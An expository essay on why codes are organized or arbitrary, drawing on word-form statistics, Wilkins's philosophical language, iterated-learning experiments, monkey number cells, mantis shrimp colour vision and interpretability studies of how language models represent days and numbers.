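A word's form is a much better guide to its grammatical class than to its meaning. In *The arbitrariness of the sign* (2011), Monaghan, Christiansen and Fitneva tested whether a statistical procedure could tell 5,000 frequent English nouns and verbs apart by their last vowel and any consonants after it. It classified 92.0% correctly, compared with 62.5% when the researchers shuffled the noun and verb labels. A fairer comparison may be 76%, the score for guessing "noun" every time, because nouns greatly outnumber verbs in the list. The beginnings of words hardly helped, with 71.6% classified correctly against 69.8% for shuffled labels. French showed the same contrast, with 89.6% correct from endings.

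Planer and Godfrey-Smith class words as organized because of this kind of pattern, and children apparently use it. Monaghan, Christiansen and Fitneva cite experiments in which children learned words for objects and actions more easily when the words sounded like typical nouns and verbs. But the organization is coarse, since a listener who works out that an unfamiliar word is a noun still has thousands of possible meanings to choose from.

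### How organization can hide errors

Vocabularies could be far more organized than they are, which suggests that organization has a disadvantage. Monaghan, Christiansen and Fitneva illustrate one possibility with farm animals. A listener is unlikely to mishear "cow" as "sheep". If the words were "feb" and "peb", the mistake would be easy to make, and nothing in the conversation would reveal it, because both animals belong on a farm. "Pig" and "wig" sound just as similar, but people seldom have reason to mention both in the same situation.

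This reverses the argument about error tolerance. In the eight-state example, it helped if a misread signal stood for a neighbouring state, but the receiver had only the signal to go on. A listener who knows the context can notice that a misheard word makes no sense and ask the speaker to repeat it.

We can work out when this matters. Suppose a vocabulary covers ten topics with ten words each, the context always reveals the topic, and the listener mishears one word in ten as a word that sounds similar. If all the words on a topic sound alike, every mistake produces another word on that topic, and the listener never notices. If the sounds are scrambled, only 9 of the 99 other words are on the right topic, so the listener notices ten mistakes out of eleven. Let h be the harm done by confusing two words on the same topic, and c the cost of correcting a mistake that the listener has noticed.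 The average cost per word is then

organized: 0.1h

scrambled: 0.1(h/11 + 10c/11)

The scrambled vocabulary is better whenever c is less than h, meaning that correcting a mistake is less trouble than an unnoticed near miss. For people, asking "What?" takes little effort, and some near misses are very harmful. The psychologist Michael Corballis gives the example of confusing edible berries with poisonous ones. For a bee, a near miss is usually harmless because she searches when she arrives. She also has little to check a dance against before she leaves. The result also depends on informative context. Without it, the listener wouldn't notice the mistakes in either vocabulary, and those in the scrambled one would usually be worse.

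Dautriche and colleagues found that words with similar meanings sound more alike than expected by chance. Pairs of words that differ by one letter were typically about 3.5 times as common among the tenth of word pairs closest in meaning as among the tenth furthest apart. The team suggests that context usually separates even similar words, or that similar forms make a language easier to learn and this outweighs the confusion. There is some evidence that the similarity causes problems, since toddlers have difficulty learning words that are alike in both sound and meaning. But avoiding confusion hasn't shaped vocabularies strongly enough to make words with similar meanings sound less alike than expected by chance.

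### John Wilkins's language

In the seventeenth century, John Wilkins, a founder of the Royal Society, designed a language with a highly organized vocabulary. Engel, Loughnane and Williams (2016), in *John Wilkins, An Essay towards a Real Character (1668)*, describe the project as a response to the defects of English, including the arbitrariness of its words. In *An essay towards a real character, and a philosophical language*, Wilkins sorted things into 40 broad classes he called genera, which he divided into about 250 "differences" and then into about 2,000 species. The letters of each word show where the thing it names belongs in this classification. Words for fish begin with "za", words for birds with "ze" and words for beasts with "zi".

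A basic word has a genus, then a consonant for the difference and a vowel for the species. (The letters "α" and "a" are different vowels.)

| Word | Genus | Difference | Species | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gαpe | Herbs, by their leaves | Fourth | Third | Tulip |
| Gαde | Herbs, by their leaves | Second | Third | Barley |
| Debα | Element | First | First | Flame |
| Deba | Element | First | Second | Comet |

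Wilkins apparently mixed up his own words. Umberto Eco, in *The Search for the Perfect Language* (1995), reports that page 415 of the essay gives "Gαde", which means barley in Wilkins's tables, as the word for tulip. The next example, which adds an "l" to move nine species along the list from tulip to ramsons (wild garlic), repeats the mistake by giving "Glαde" instead of "Glαpe". Monaghan retells the story in both of his papers but relies on Eco each time, so the three accounts are really one report. Eco's correction fits the rules of the language, since tulip is in the fourth difference and therefore needs a "p".

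The slip shows why such errors are hard to spot. "Gαde" is a correctly formed word for a plant, so it looks right in an example about plants. Eco could identify the mistake because the English word "tulip" stood beside it, and changing one letter can't turn "tulip" into "barley". One slip in a book of more than 600 pages doesn't show that such errors were common, though, and it may have been an ordinary copying mistake.

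How much a wrong letter changes a word's meaning depends on its position. A wrong final vowel gives another species in the same group, such as a comet instead of a flame. A wrong consonant in "Gαde" gives a different group of herbs, and a wrong first letter can turn a plant into an animal. Letters that sound alike don't necessarily mark neighbouring groups, since "b" stands for the first difference and "p" for the fourth. So the language is organized through shared parts, as sentences are, and not by how similar its letters sound.

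Wilkins's language also works poorly for new cases. Eco changes "Detα", the word for rainbow, into "Denα", which would mean the first species in the ninth difference of the genus Element. Wilkins's tables have no such species, and nobody could work out from the word what it would be. Eco contrasts this with an empty box in the periodic table, where chemists know from the atomic number and weight what to look for. A new bee dance is more like the empty box, because the number of waggles determines a distance.

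Building a classification into the words also makes it harder to revise. Wilkins classed whales as fish, so correcting the mistake in his language would have required a new word for "whale". English speakers could keep using the same word when biologists reclassified the animal.

### Simulations and learning experiments

Gasser (2004), in *The Origins of Arbitrariness in Language*, proposed another disadvantage of organization: it crowds words together. He trained artificial neural networks on small languages in which each form and each meaning consisted of three values, each with ten possibilities. In an "iconic" language, which is close to what "organized" means here, form and meaning agreed on two of the three values, so the form 3, 2, 8 might mean 3, 5, 8. In an arbitrary language, forms and meanings were paired at random. Noise sometimes shifted a value by one.

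With 15 words, the networks learned the iconic language better throughout. With 100 words, they learned the iconic language better at first, but later did better with the arbitrary one. Gasser attributes this to the matching requirement, which leaves fewer ways to make words distinct. There are 1,000 possible forms and 1,000 possible meanings, so an arbitrary language can draw on a million pairings, but form and meaning agree on at least two values in only 28,000 of them. When he added a fourth value, the long-term advantage of the arbitrary language disappeared.

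The effect of vocabulary size fits Monaghan and colleagues' finding that, in English, words children learn early contribute more to the match between sound and meaning than words they learn later. A small child knows few words, so similar forms cause less confusion. But Monaghan, Christiansen and Fitneva doubt that real vocabularies are so arbitrary because words are crowded together, since speech sounds vary in many more than three or four ways and words use only a small part of the space of possible forms.

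In a second simulation, Gasser trained a network that sorted pairs of forms and meanings into categories, ideally one for each word. The network chose the right meaning more often with the arbitrary language, but its answers were slightly closer to the intended meaning on average with the iconic one. Shea's examples involve the same choice between frequent small errors and rarer large ones.

Monaghan, Christiansen and Fitneva tested people as well as networks. Students at a Canadian university learned 12 nonsense words for 12 pictures, six of actions and six of objects. Half the words had one kind of consonant and vowel, and half had another. In the systematic version, one kind of word always went with actions and the other with objects. In the arbitrary version, each kind was split evenly between actions and objects. After each of four rounds of training, the students heard a word and picked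 one of the 12 pictures.

The systematic version made it much easier to choose a picture of the right category, but made no significant difference to how often students chose exactly the right picture. The researchers then put a short extra word before each nonsense word as context, using one for actions and another for objects. With this context, students with arbitrary words improved more, by 35 percentage points between the first and last tests compared with 18 for those with systematic words. The advantage of arbitrary words was clearer in a simulated network, which learned the whole arbitrary vocabulary in about 190 rounds, compared with 278 for the systematic one.

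The human result is weaker than it sounds, because the two groups had only 12 students each and didn't differ significantly when averaged over all four tests. The arbitrary group also had more room to improve. It started lower because systematic words let students narrow the choice to six pictures from the beginning, while the arbitrary group first had to learn what the extra words meant.

In a third experiment, students did best with a mixed vocabulary, in which the last consonant of each word marked its category and the rest was arbitrary. They chose exactly the right picture 61% of the time, compared with 48% for a fully arbitrary vocabulary, and the right category 81% of the time, compared with 73%. Common English nouns and verbs have a similar structure, with endings that reveal the class and beginnings that distinguish individual words. The researchers also note that sound is a more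 reliable guide to grammatical class for rare words than for common ones. This makes sense if sound has to make up for context, because learners hear rare words in fewer contexts.

### Languages passed along chains of learners

Nobody designed the endings that separate nouns from verbs, so something in how people learn or use languages must produce such patterns. In 2008 Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith published an experiment in which they watched structure develop. Participants learned an "alien" language of written words for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. Each participant studied about half of the words and then named all 27 pictures. The participants were arranged in chains of ten. The first in each chain learned random strings of syllables, and each later participant learned from the previous one's answers.

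The languages became easier to learn mainly because they lost words. One chain ended up with only five. Everything that moved horizontally was "tuge" and everything that moved in a spiral was "poi", while bouncing things had a different word for each shape. Learners could name a picture they hadn't studied, because a new thing that moved horizontally was also "tuge". Such a language covers new cases as the vervets' broad alarm calls do, by ignoring differences, so nobody can use it to tell a red square from a blue one.

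In a second experiment, the researchers filtered out ambiguity. If a participant used the same word for several pictures, the next participant could see it with only one of them. The languages then kept many more words and developed meaningful parts. In one chain, the first letter came to mark colour, with "n" for black, "l" for blue and "r" for red, and the ending marked movement, with "-plo" for bouncing. The participants didn't plan this, since they thought they were just reproducing what they had learned.

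Each learner saw only part of the language, which created a bottleneck. A word that the next learner didn't study could survive if it was regular, because the learner could work it out from other words, but an irregular one disappeared. Ambiguous words could also pass through the bottleneck easily, but the filter prevented this. So these languages became organized because learners had to name new things, and tolerance of errors played no part. Each newcomer also inherited a whole language and could change many words at once. This avoids the difficulty in Fontanari and Perlovsky's simulations, where an agent with a better code did badly because nobody else understood it.

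Later experiments replaced the filter with a real need to communicate. In 2015 Kirby, Monica Tamariz, Cornish and Smith had pairs of people learn a language and use it with each other. Languages passed from one pair to the next developed meaningful parts, but a pair that kept communicating with each other settled on distinct words with little structure. Limor Raviv, Antje Meyer and Shiri Lev-Ari showed in 2019 that structure can also develop without new learners if a group of four keeps having to talk about new things. In both studies, people had to deal with words or things they hadn't met before.

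The experiments may exaggerate how easily structure arises. The participants already spoke languages with meaningful parts, and the pictures in the 2008 study systematically combined shapes, colours and movements. Participants also read the words on a screen, so they could not mishear them. In the chain with colour letters, the words for a black thing and a similar blue thing could differ by a single letter, and such similarity makes errors hard to notice in speech.

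In 2017 Jon Carr, Smith, Cornish and Kirby replaced the grid with random triangles, which vary continuously in size, shape and position. When participants had to both learn the words and communicate with them, they grouped the triangles into categories and gave related categories words with similar fragments. The fragments had no clear meanings of their own, so the words were closer to mere organization than to the composition found in sentences.

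## What recordings from brains and artificial neural networks show

Dances, alarm calls and words pass between individuals, but Shea's main example of an organized family is a brain cell whose firing rate is proportional to a number of objects. Recordings from monkeys show how closely real cells fit this idealization.

### Cells that respond to number

In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) recorded from 57 cells in LIP, a part of the parietal cortex that helps to direct eye movements. In each trial, a macaque saw 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots for 400 milliseconds and then looked at a target on the other side of the screen to get a drink. It didn't have to judge the number of dots. Even so, 14 of the cells fired faster when there were more dots, and 17 fired more slowly. Those 14 averaged about 22 more spikes a second for 32 dots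 than for 2. The effect of number remained after the team allowed for the size, density, colour and total area of the dots.

Each of these cells has an organized family of firing rates, since similar rates go with similar numbers. But Shea's adding circuit might not work with them. The cells already fired about 14 times a second before any dots appeared, which would make the circuit's totals wrong. The cells' scale is also unclear. In the cells whose rates rose, the rates fitted the number of dots and its logarithm about equally well, and if the scale is logarithmic, the circuit would multiply the numbers instead of adding them.

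Cells whose firing rates fall as the number of objects grows could still be used for addition, with an extra step. Suppose a cell fires 40 times a second when there are no objects, and one time fewer per second for each object. Groups of 3 and 5 objects then produce rates of 37 and 35, which add up to 72. Subtracting 40 leaves 32, the rate for 8 objects.

Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller had earlier found number cells of another kind, which fire most for one number and less for numbers farther from it. According to Roitman and colleagues, about 20% of the cells Nieder and Miller recorded in the posterior parietal cortex responded to number, but only 10 of the 77 in LIP did. Nieder and Miller showed one to five items near the centre of gaze, whereas Roitman's team placed the dots where each LIP cell was most sensitive, which may be why more than half of the team's cells responded.

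At first sight, cells with preferred numbers look like the opposite of an organized system. Shea imagines an animal with separate detectors for flowers with 3, 7 and 11 petals, and no useful similarity between the detectors. Real number cells differ from these because their responses overlap. Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second for its preferred number, 12 times for the numbers next to it and 4 times for the numbers two away:

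| Preferred number of the cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rates for 3 objects | 4 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Firing rates for 4 objects | 0 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Firing rates for 5 objects | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 4 |

If we treat the whole row of rates as the vehicle, similar numbers have similar vehicles. The cell-by-cell differences between the rows for 3 and 4 add up to 40, while those between the rows for 3 and 5 add up to 64. One rule also covers every row, because the peak is always at the number of objects. However, once two numbers no longer excite any of the same cells, moving them further apart doesn't make their rows any less similar. The rows for 3 and 8 differ by 104, and so do the rows for 3 and 80.

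Adding the rates for two numbers no longer gives the sum of the numbers. The rows for 3 and 5 add up to 4, 12, 24, 24, 24, 12, 4, a pattern centred on 4, the average of 3 and 5. A single cell that added up all the rates could not add the numbers either, because every number from 3 upwards produces the same total of 52 spikes.

One solution is to connect every pair of numbers to a cell for their sum, but that requires the kind of long list that organization was supposed to avoid. Another is to multiply each cell's rate by its preferred number before summing. For 3 objects this gives 4×1 + 12×2 + 20×3 + 12×4 + 4×5 = 156, or 52 for each object. A cell whose inputs were weighted this way would fire in proportion to the number of objects, and two such cells could feed the simple adder. So a population of cells with preferred numbers can be organized and still need a conversion before it can add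 by summing rates.

The brain may also convert in the other direction. Roitman and colleagues describe two computer models in which units whose activity rises with number feed units that each respond most to a particular number. They suggest that LIP cells might feed the cells Nieder's group found in the same way.

There is also indirect evidence that human vision uses cells that respond most to particular numbers. In *Visual adaptation reveals multichannel coding for numerosity*, people who had adapted to displays of 50 dots generally underestimated smaller numbers and overestimated larger ones, across a range from 10 to 250. This would be expected if adaptation weakens cells that respond most to numbers near 50. A display of 40 dots would then excite those cells less than usual, moving the peak of the activity pattern further below 50. If the system had only cells whose responses steadily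 rise or fall with number, adaptation should shift all the estimates in one direction.

### Confusing one number with another

When monkeys and people can't count the items in a display, they tend to confuse numbers whose ratio is close to one. In 2007 Jessica Cantlon and Elizabeth Brannon tested this with addition. Two monkeys and a group of college students saw two sets of dots, one after the other, and had to choose the display that matched the total. They didn't have time to count. The monkeys were right 76% of the time and the students 94%. Both did worse when the wrong display was closer in number to the right one.

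Weber's law describes the pattern. Suppose an animal's estimates follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is 20% of the true number. It will misjudge which of two groups is larger about 1% of the time for 4 and 8 objects, and equally often for 8 and 16, but about 22% of the time for 8 and 10 and 36% for 9 and 10. It therefore makes most of its mistakes between groups of nearly the same size, where choosing the smaller one does little harm. Shea expects organization to have this benefit.

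We can't infer from Weber's law which scale the brain uses, because constant noise on a logarithmic scale has nearly the same effect as noise that grows with the number on a linear scale. Near misses don't prove that the code is organized either, because an animal that overlooks one dot in ten will be nearly right even if its brain stores the result in a scrambled code.

Recordings can help distinguish mistakes in seeing from later ones. For *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, researchers trained monkeys to make the number of hand movements indicated by dots or a learned sign, then signal that they had finished. The monkeys did better with signs, perhaps because dots are harder to see accurately. Cells in VIP, a neighbour of LIP, responded most strongly to particular numbers, and their combined activity reflected whether a monkey made too many movements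 or too few. The errors were therefore present in the number code, although they may have started earlier.

It is harder to show that animals rely on these cells. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* reports using a drug to silence part of the region in monkeys. They became worse at both choosing by number and a colour task, so the region's contribution isn't specific to number. The monkeys also did better when the display with more dots had the larger total area, so they were partly using area even when their task was to judge number. This makes it harder to apply Shea's proposal that the animal's task can be used to decide whether a circuit represents number or area.

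### The mantis shrimp's colour receptors

Shea suggests the mantis shrimp, a predatory crustacean, as a possible example of an unorganized system inside an animal. Hanne Thoen and colleagues reported in *A different form of color vision in mantis shrimp* (2014) that mantis shrimp are worse than people at telling similar colours apart, even though some species have 12 types of colour receptor and people have three. The shrimp need a difference of 15 to 25 nanometres in wavelength to distinguish two lights, compared with 1 to 8 for people.

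*Evolution of neural computations* (Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues, 2014) explains this by proposing that the most active receptor alone determines the colour, without the shrimp's brain comparing receptors. Nine of the receptor types cover wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres, or about 33 nanometres each, so two different lights often excite the same receptor most and look the same. The animal loses precision but can identify colours quickly with a small brain.

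If this is right, each receptor works rather like a separate signal with its own meaning. But poor discrimination alone doesn't show that the system is unorganized, because a coarse scale also misses small differences. The system would be organized if the shrimp treated the colours of neighbouring receptors as more alike than those of distant ones. One could test this by training a shrimp to find food at a green target and then offering it a choice between yellow and red.

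Zaidi and colleagues also simulated a larger population of 279 colour cells, based on recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, where many cells prefer a narrow range of colours. The preference of the most active cell was a fairly accurate guide to which of 45 colours the simulated animal was seeing. When noise makes the wrong cell the most active in a population like this, that cell usually has a preference similar to the right one's, so mistakes can stay small even if no later stage compares the cells.

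Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that mantis shrimps never compare signals from their receptors. An earlier study had found that one species couldn't distinguish a pale blue from grey, which fitted the idea because pale colours and greys excite the 12 receptors in similar patterns. But Streets, England and Marshall (2022), in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*, found that another species, *Haptosquilla trispinosa*, could distinguish both strong and pale colours from grey. It did better with pale red and pale blue than with stronger red and blue.

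Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system of stomatopod*, then tested the same species under coloured light. They trained each animal to take food from a target of one colour and ignore two grey ones, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Under red light, red and grey targets excite mostly the same few receptors. Knowing which receptor is most active therefore helps little, but comparing how strongly the receptors respond could distinguish the targets.

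Animals trained on red chose correctly 75% of the time in natural light and 74% in red light. Those trained on green scored 71% in natural light and 76% in green light. Those trained on blue fell from 76% in natural light to 40% in blue light, which isn't reliably better than guessing, though only four of them completed the test. According to the researchers' model of the eye, blue and grey looked very similar in blue light, which may explain the failure.

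Wang and Marshall conclude that the mantis shrimp combines two methods of processing colour. Its colour receptors lie in four rows, and Wang and Marshall propose that the brain compares receptors within a row and also uses separate bins for broad ranges of colour. If so, part of the system may be organized, since a gradual change in colour would gradually change the balance between two receptors. That would make the mantis shrimp a doubtful example of a wholly unorganized system, though the experiments don't show whether it has one scale of similarity for all colours.

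### Symbols in artificial networks

Artificial neural networks consist of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart contrast two ways such a network can represent things. A local representation gives each thing its own unit. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity across many units, each of which helps to represent many things.

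They argue that distributed patterns make a network generalize automatically. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, it also becomes more likely to treat gorillas as liking onions. Suppose that "chimpanzee" activates units A, B and C, and "gorilla" activates A, B and D. Learning the fact about chimpanzees strengthens the connection from each of A, B and C to "likes onions" by one. The chimpanzee pattern now adds three to the activity of "likes onions" and the gorilla pattern adds two, although nobody taught the network anything about gorillas.

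This benefit differs from the bees' ability to use a new dance because the network already had both patterns, and similarity spreads a new fact from one to the other. This spreading does harm if the similarity is misleading. If the patterns for Pam and Sam overlapped, learning Pam's birthday could interfere with the network's memory of Sam's. But further learning can limit the damage. If the network learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it weakens the connections from the units that all apes share, and the fact about chimpanzees then depends mainly on the units that distinguish them from other apes.

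Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton use this contrast to define symbols in a 2015 review of deep learning, which Shea quotes. By their definition, the only thing that matters about a symbol is whether it is identical to another symbol. Names are symbols in this sense, but activity patterns in networks usually aren't, because similarities between them affect later processing.

Shea's clothing example is an exception, since each region of similar patterns works as a symbol. He also describes mixed cases. A network might use separate regions for categories such as dogs and chairs, while a pattern's position within its region represents the individual's size. A small shift within the "dog" region would then represent a slightly larger dog, but a shift across the boundary would produce an unrelated output. The pattern works as a symbol for the category, while its representation of size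 is organized.

The reverse happens in his network that orders individuals by social dominance. Each region is a symbol, but the order of the regions represents rank. These examples are hypothetical, but researchers have since tested how much similarity between patterns matters in language models, which are large networks trained to predict text.

### Days of the week in a language model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations from questions with the same correct answer. The averages for the seven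 days lay in calendar order around a loop. The averages for ages and for letters of the alphabet lay in order along open curves.

To find out whether this layout affects the answers, the team replaced the activations in a late layer with points along the loop. Nearby points on the loop led to similar answers. As the team moved from Monday towards Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they instead moved in a straight line across the middle of the loop, the answer jumped between days that aren't next to each other.

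Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the intervention in an early layer, where the rest of the network still had to process the change. Steps near one of the days now changed the output little, while equal steps through the gap between two days changed it a lot. They suggest that the earlier result was smooth because activations in a late layer affect the answer fairly directly.

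The researchers also tested whether points between two days mean anything, such as a time of day. For sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. An equally large move in a direction that did correspond to early and late changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", mostly produced activations in line with one day or the other rather than between the two, but closer to the centre of the loop.

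Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than like a continuous ring. This resembles Shea's network with individuals in order of dominance, but only if later processing uses the order. Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that a model can have such a circle without using it to calculate. Their result may be partly due to studying days, since no day lies between Monday and Tuesday that a point in the gap could represent.

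A model can develop an orderly layout before it can use it. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that the model OLMo-2-7B developed such layouts for numbers and months long before it learned to step from one to the next. Patterns in the training text may be enough to produce the order, much as the history of amino acids may have given the genetic code its order without selection for error tolerance. By Planer and Godfrey-Smith's definition, such a layout would be organized only once something responded to it.

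### Comparing numbers in artificial networks

There is better evidence that models use the order of numbers. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pairs of numbers and asked for the larger. The activations for different numbers lay on a curve, but the team found one direction along which position increased with the number's size. They showed that the comparison depended on this direction by copying activations from one question into another. For instance, if the model is comparing 3 with 10 and the activations for 60 replace those for 3, it treats the first number as larger but still answers "3". Copying only the position along the size direction was often enough to change which number the model chose.

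The model then compares the two sizes in stages. It first adds their activations, which lie in nearly separate directions, so both sizes can still be recovered from the sum. Some units compare the numbers only within limited ranges, and later units combine the results into a comparison that works for the whole range. This fits Shea's claim that organized families are useful for computation, though the circuit is less simple than his adder. The model also holds both sizes at once and responds to which is greater, so the pair may be a small structural representation. In the experiments, changing these activations was enough to change the answer, but the model may have other ways of reaching it.

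A much smaller network comes closest to Shea's mixed cases. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained it to read a series of numbers from 1 to 1,000 and give the largest so far. The network has to find the largest number and also name it, and a simple scale is good for only the first of these jobs. Suppose the activations for a number n are aₙp, where p is a fixed direction and aₙ is a positive size that grows with n. If the network scores each possible answer j by multiplying the activations by a list of weights uⱼ and adding up the results, the score is

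aₙ(p · uⱼ)

The size aₙ multiplies every score equally, so the same answer wins whatever the number is. The network can compare the numbers but can't tell which one it has found. (This limit depends on the type of scoring, and doesn't apply if each answer also has a fixed bonus of its own.)

The trained network solved the problem by combining a scale for size with a component that identified the number. The team replaced each component separately with that of a larger number. Replacing only the size component made the network keep treating the original number as the largest, even after a bigger one had appeared, in 40% of the cases where a complete swap should have had that effect. It made the network give the larger number's name less than 1% of the time. Replacing only the identifying component changed the name in 92% of cases but affected the order in less than 3%.

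Similarity in size therefore matters for comparing the numbers, while naming them depends mainly on telling them apart. The second component also has an orderly, curved layout, so it isn't a set of pure symbols. The network has only one processing layer, so large models may not separate the two functions as neatly.

The same experiment shows why it is risky to infer from recordings alone which features of the activity a network or brain uses. The researchers could predict the numbers almost perfectly by applying a fitted formula to the network's activations, but that formula relied mostly on a different direction from the one that controlled the comparison. Similarly, much of the evidence about number cells in monkeys shows that firing rates carry information about number, but not which features of the firing the rest of the brain responds to.
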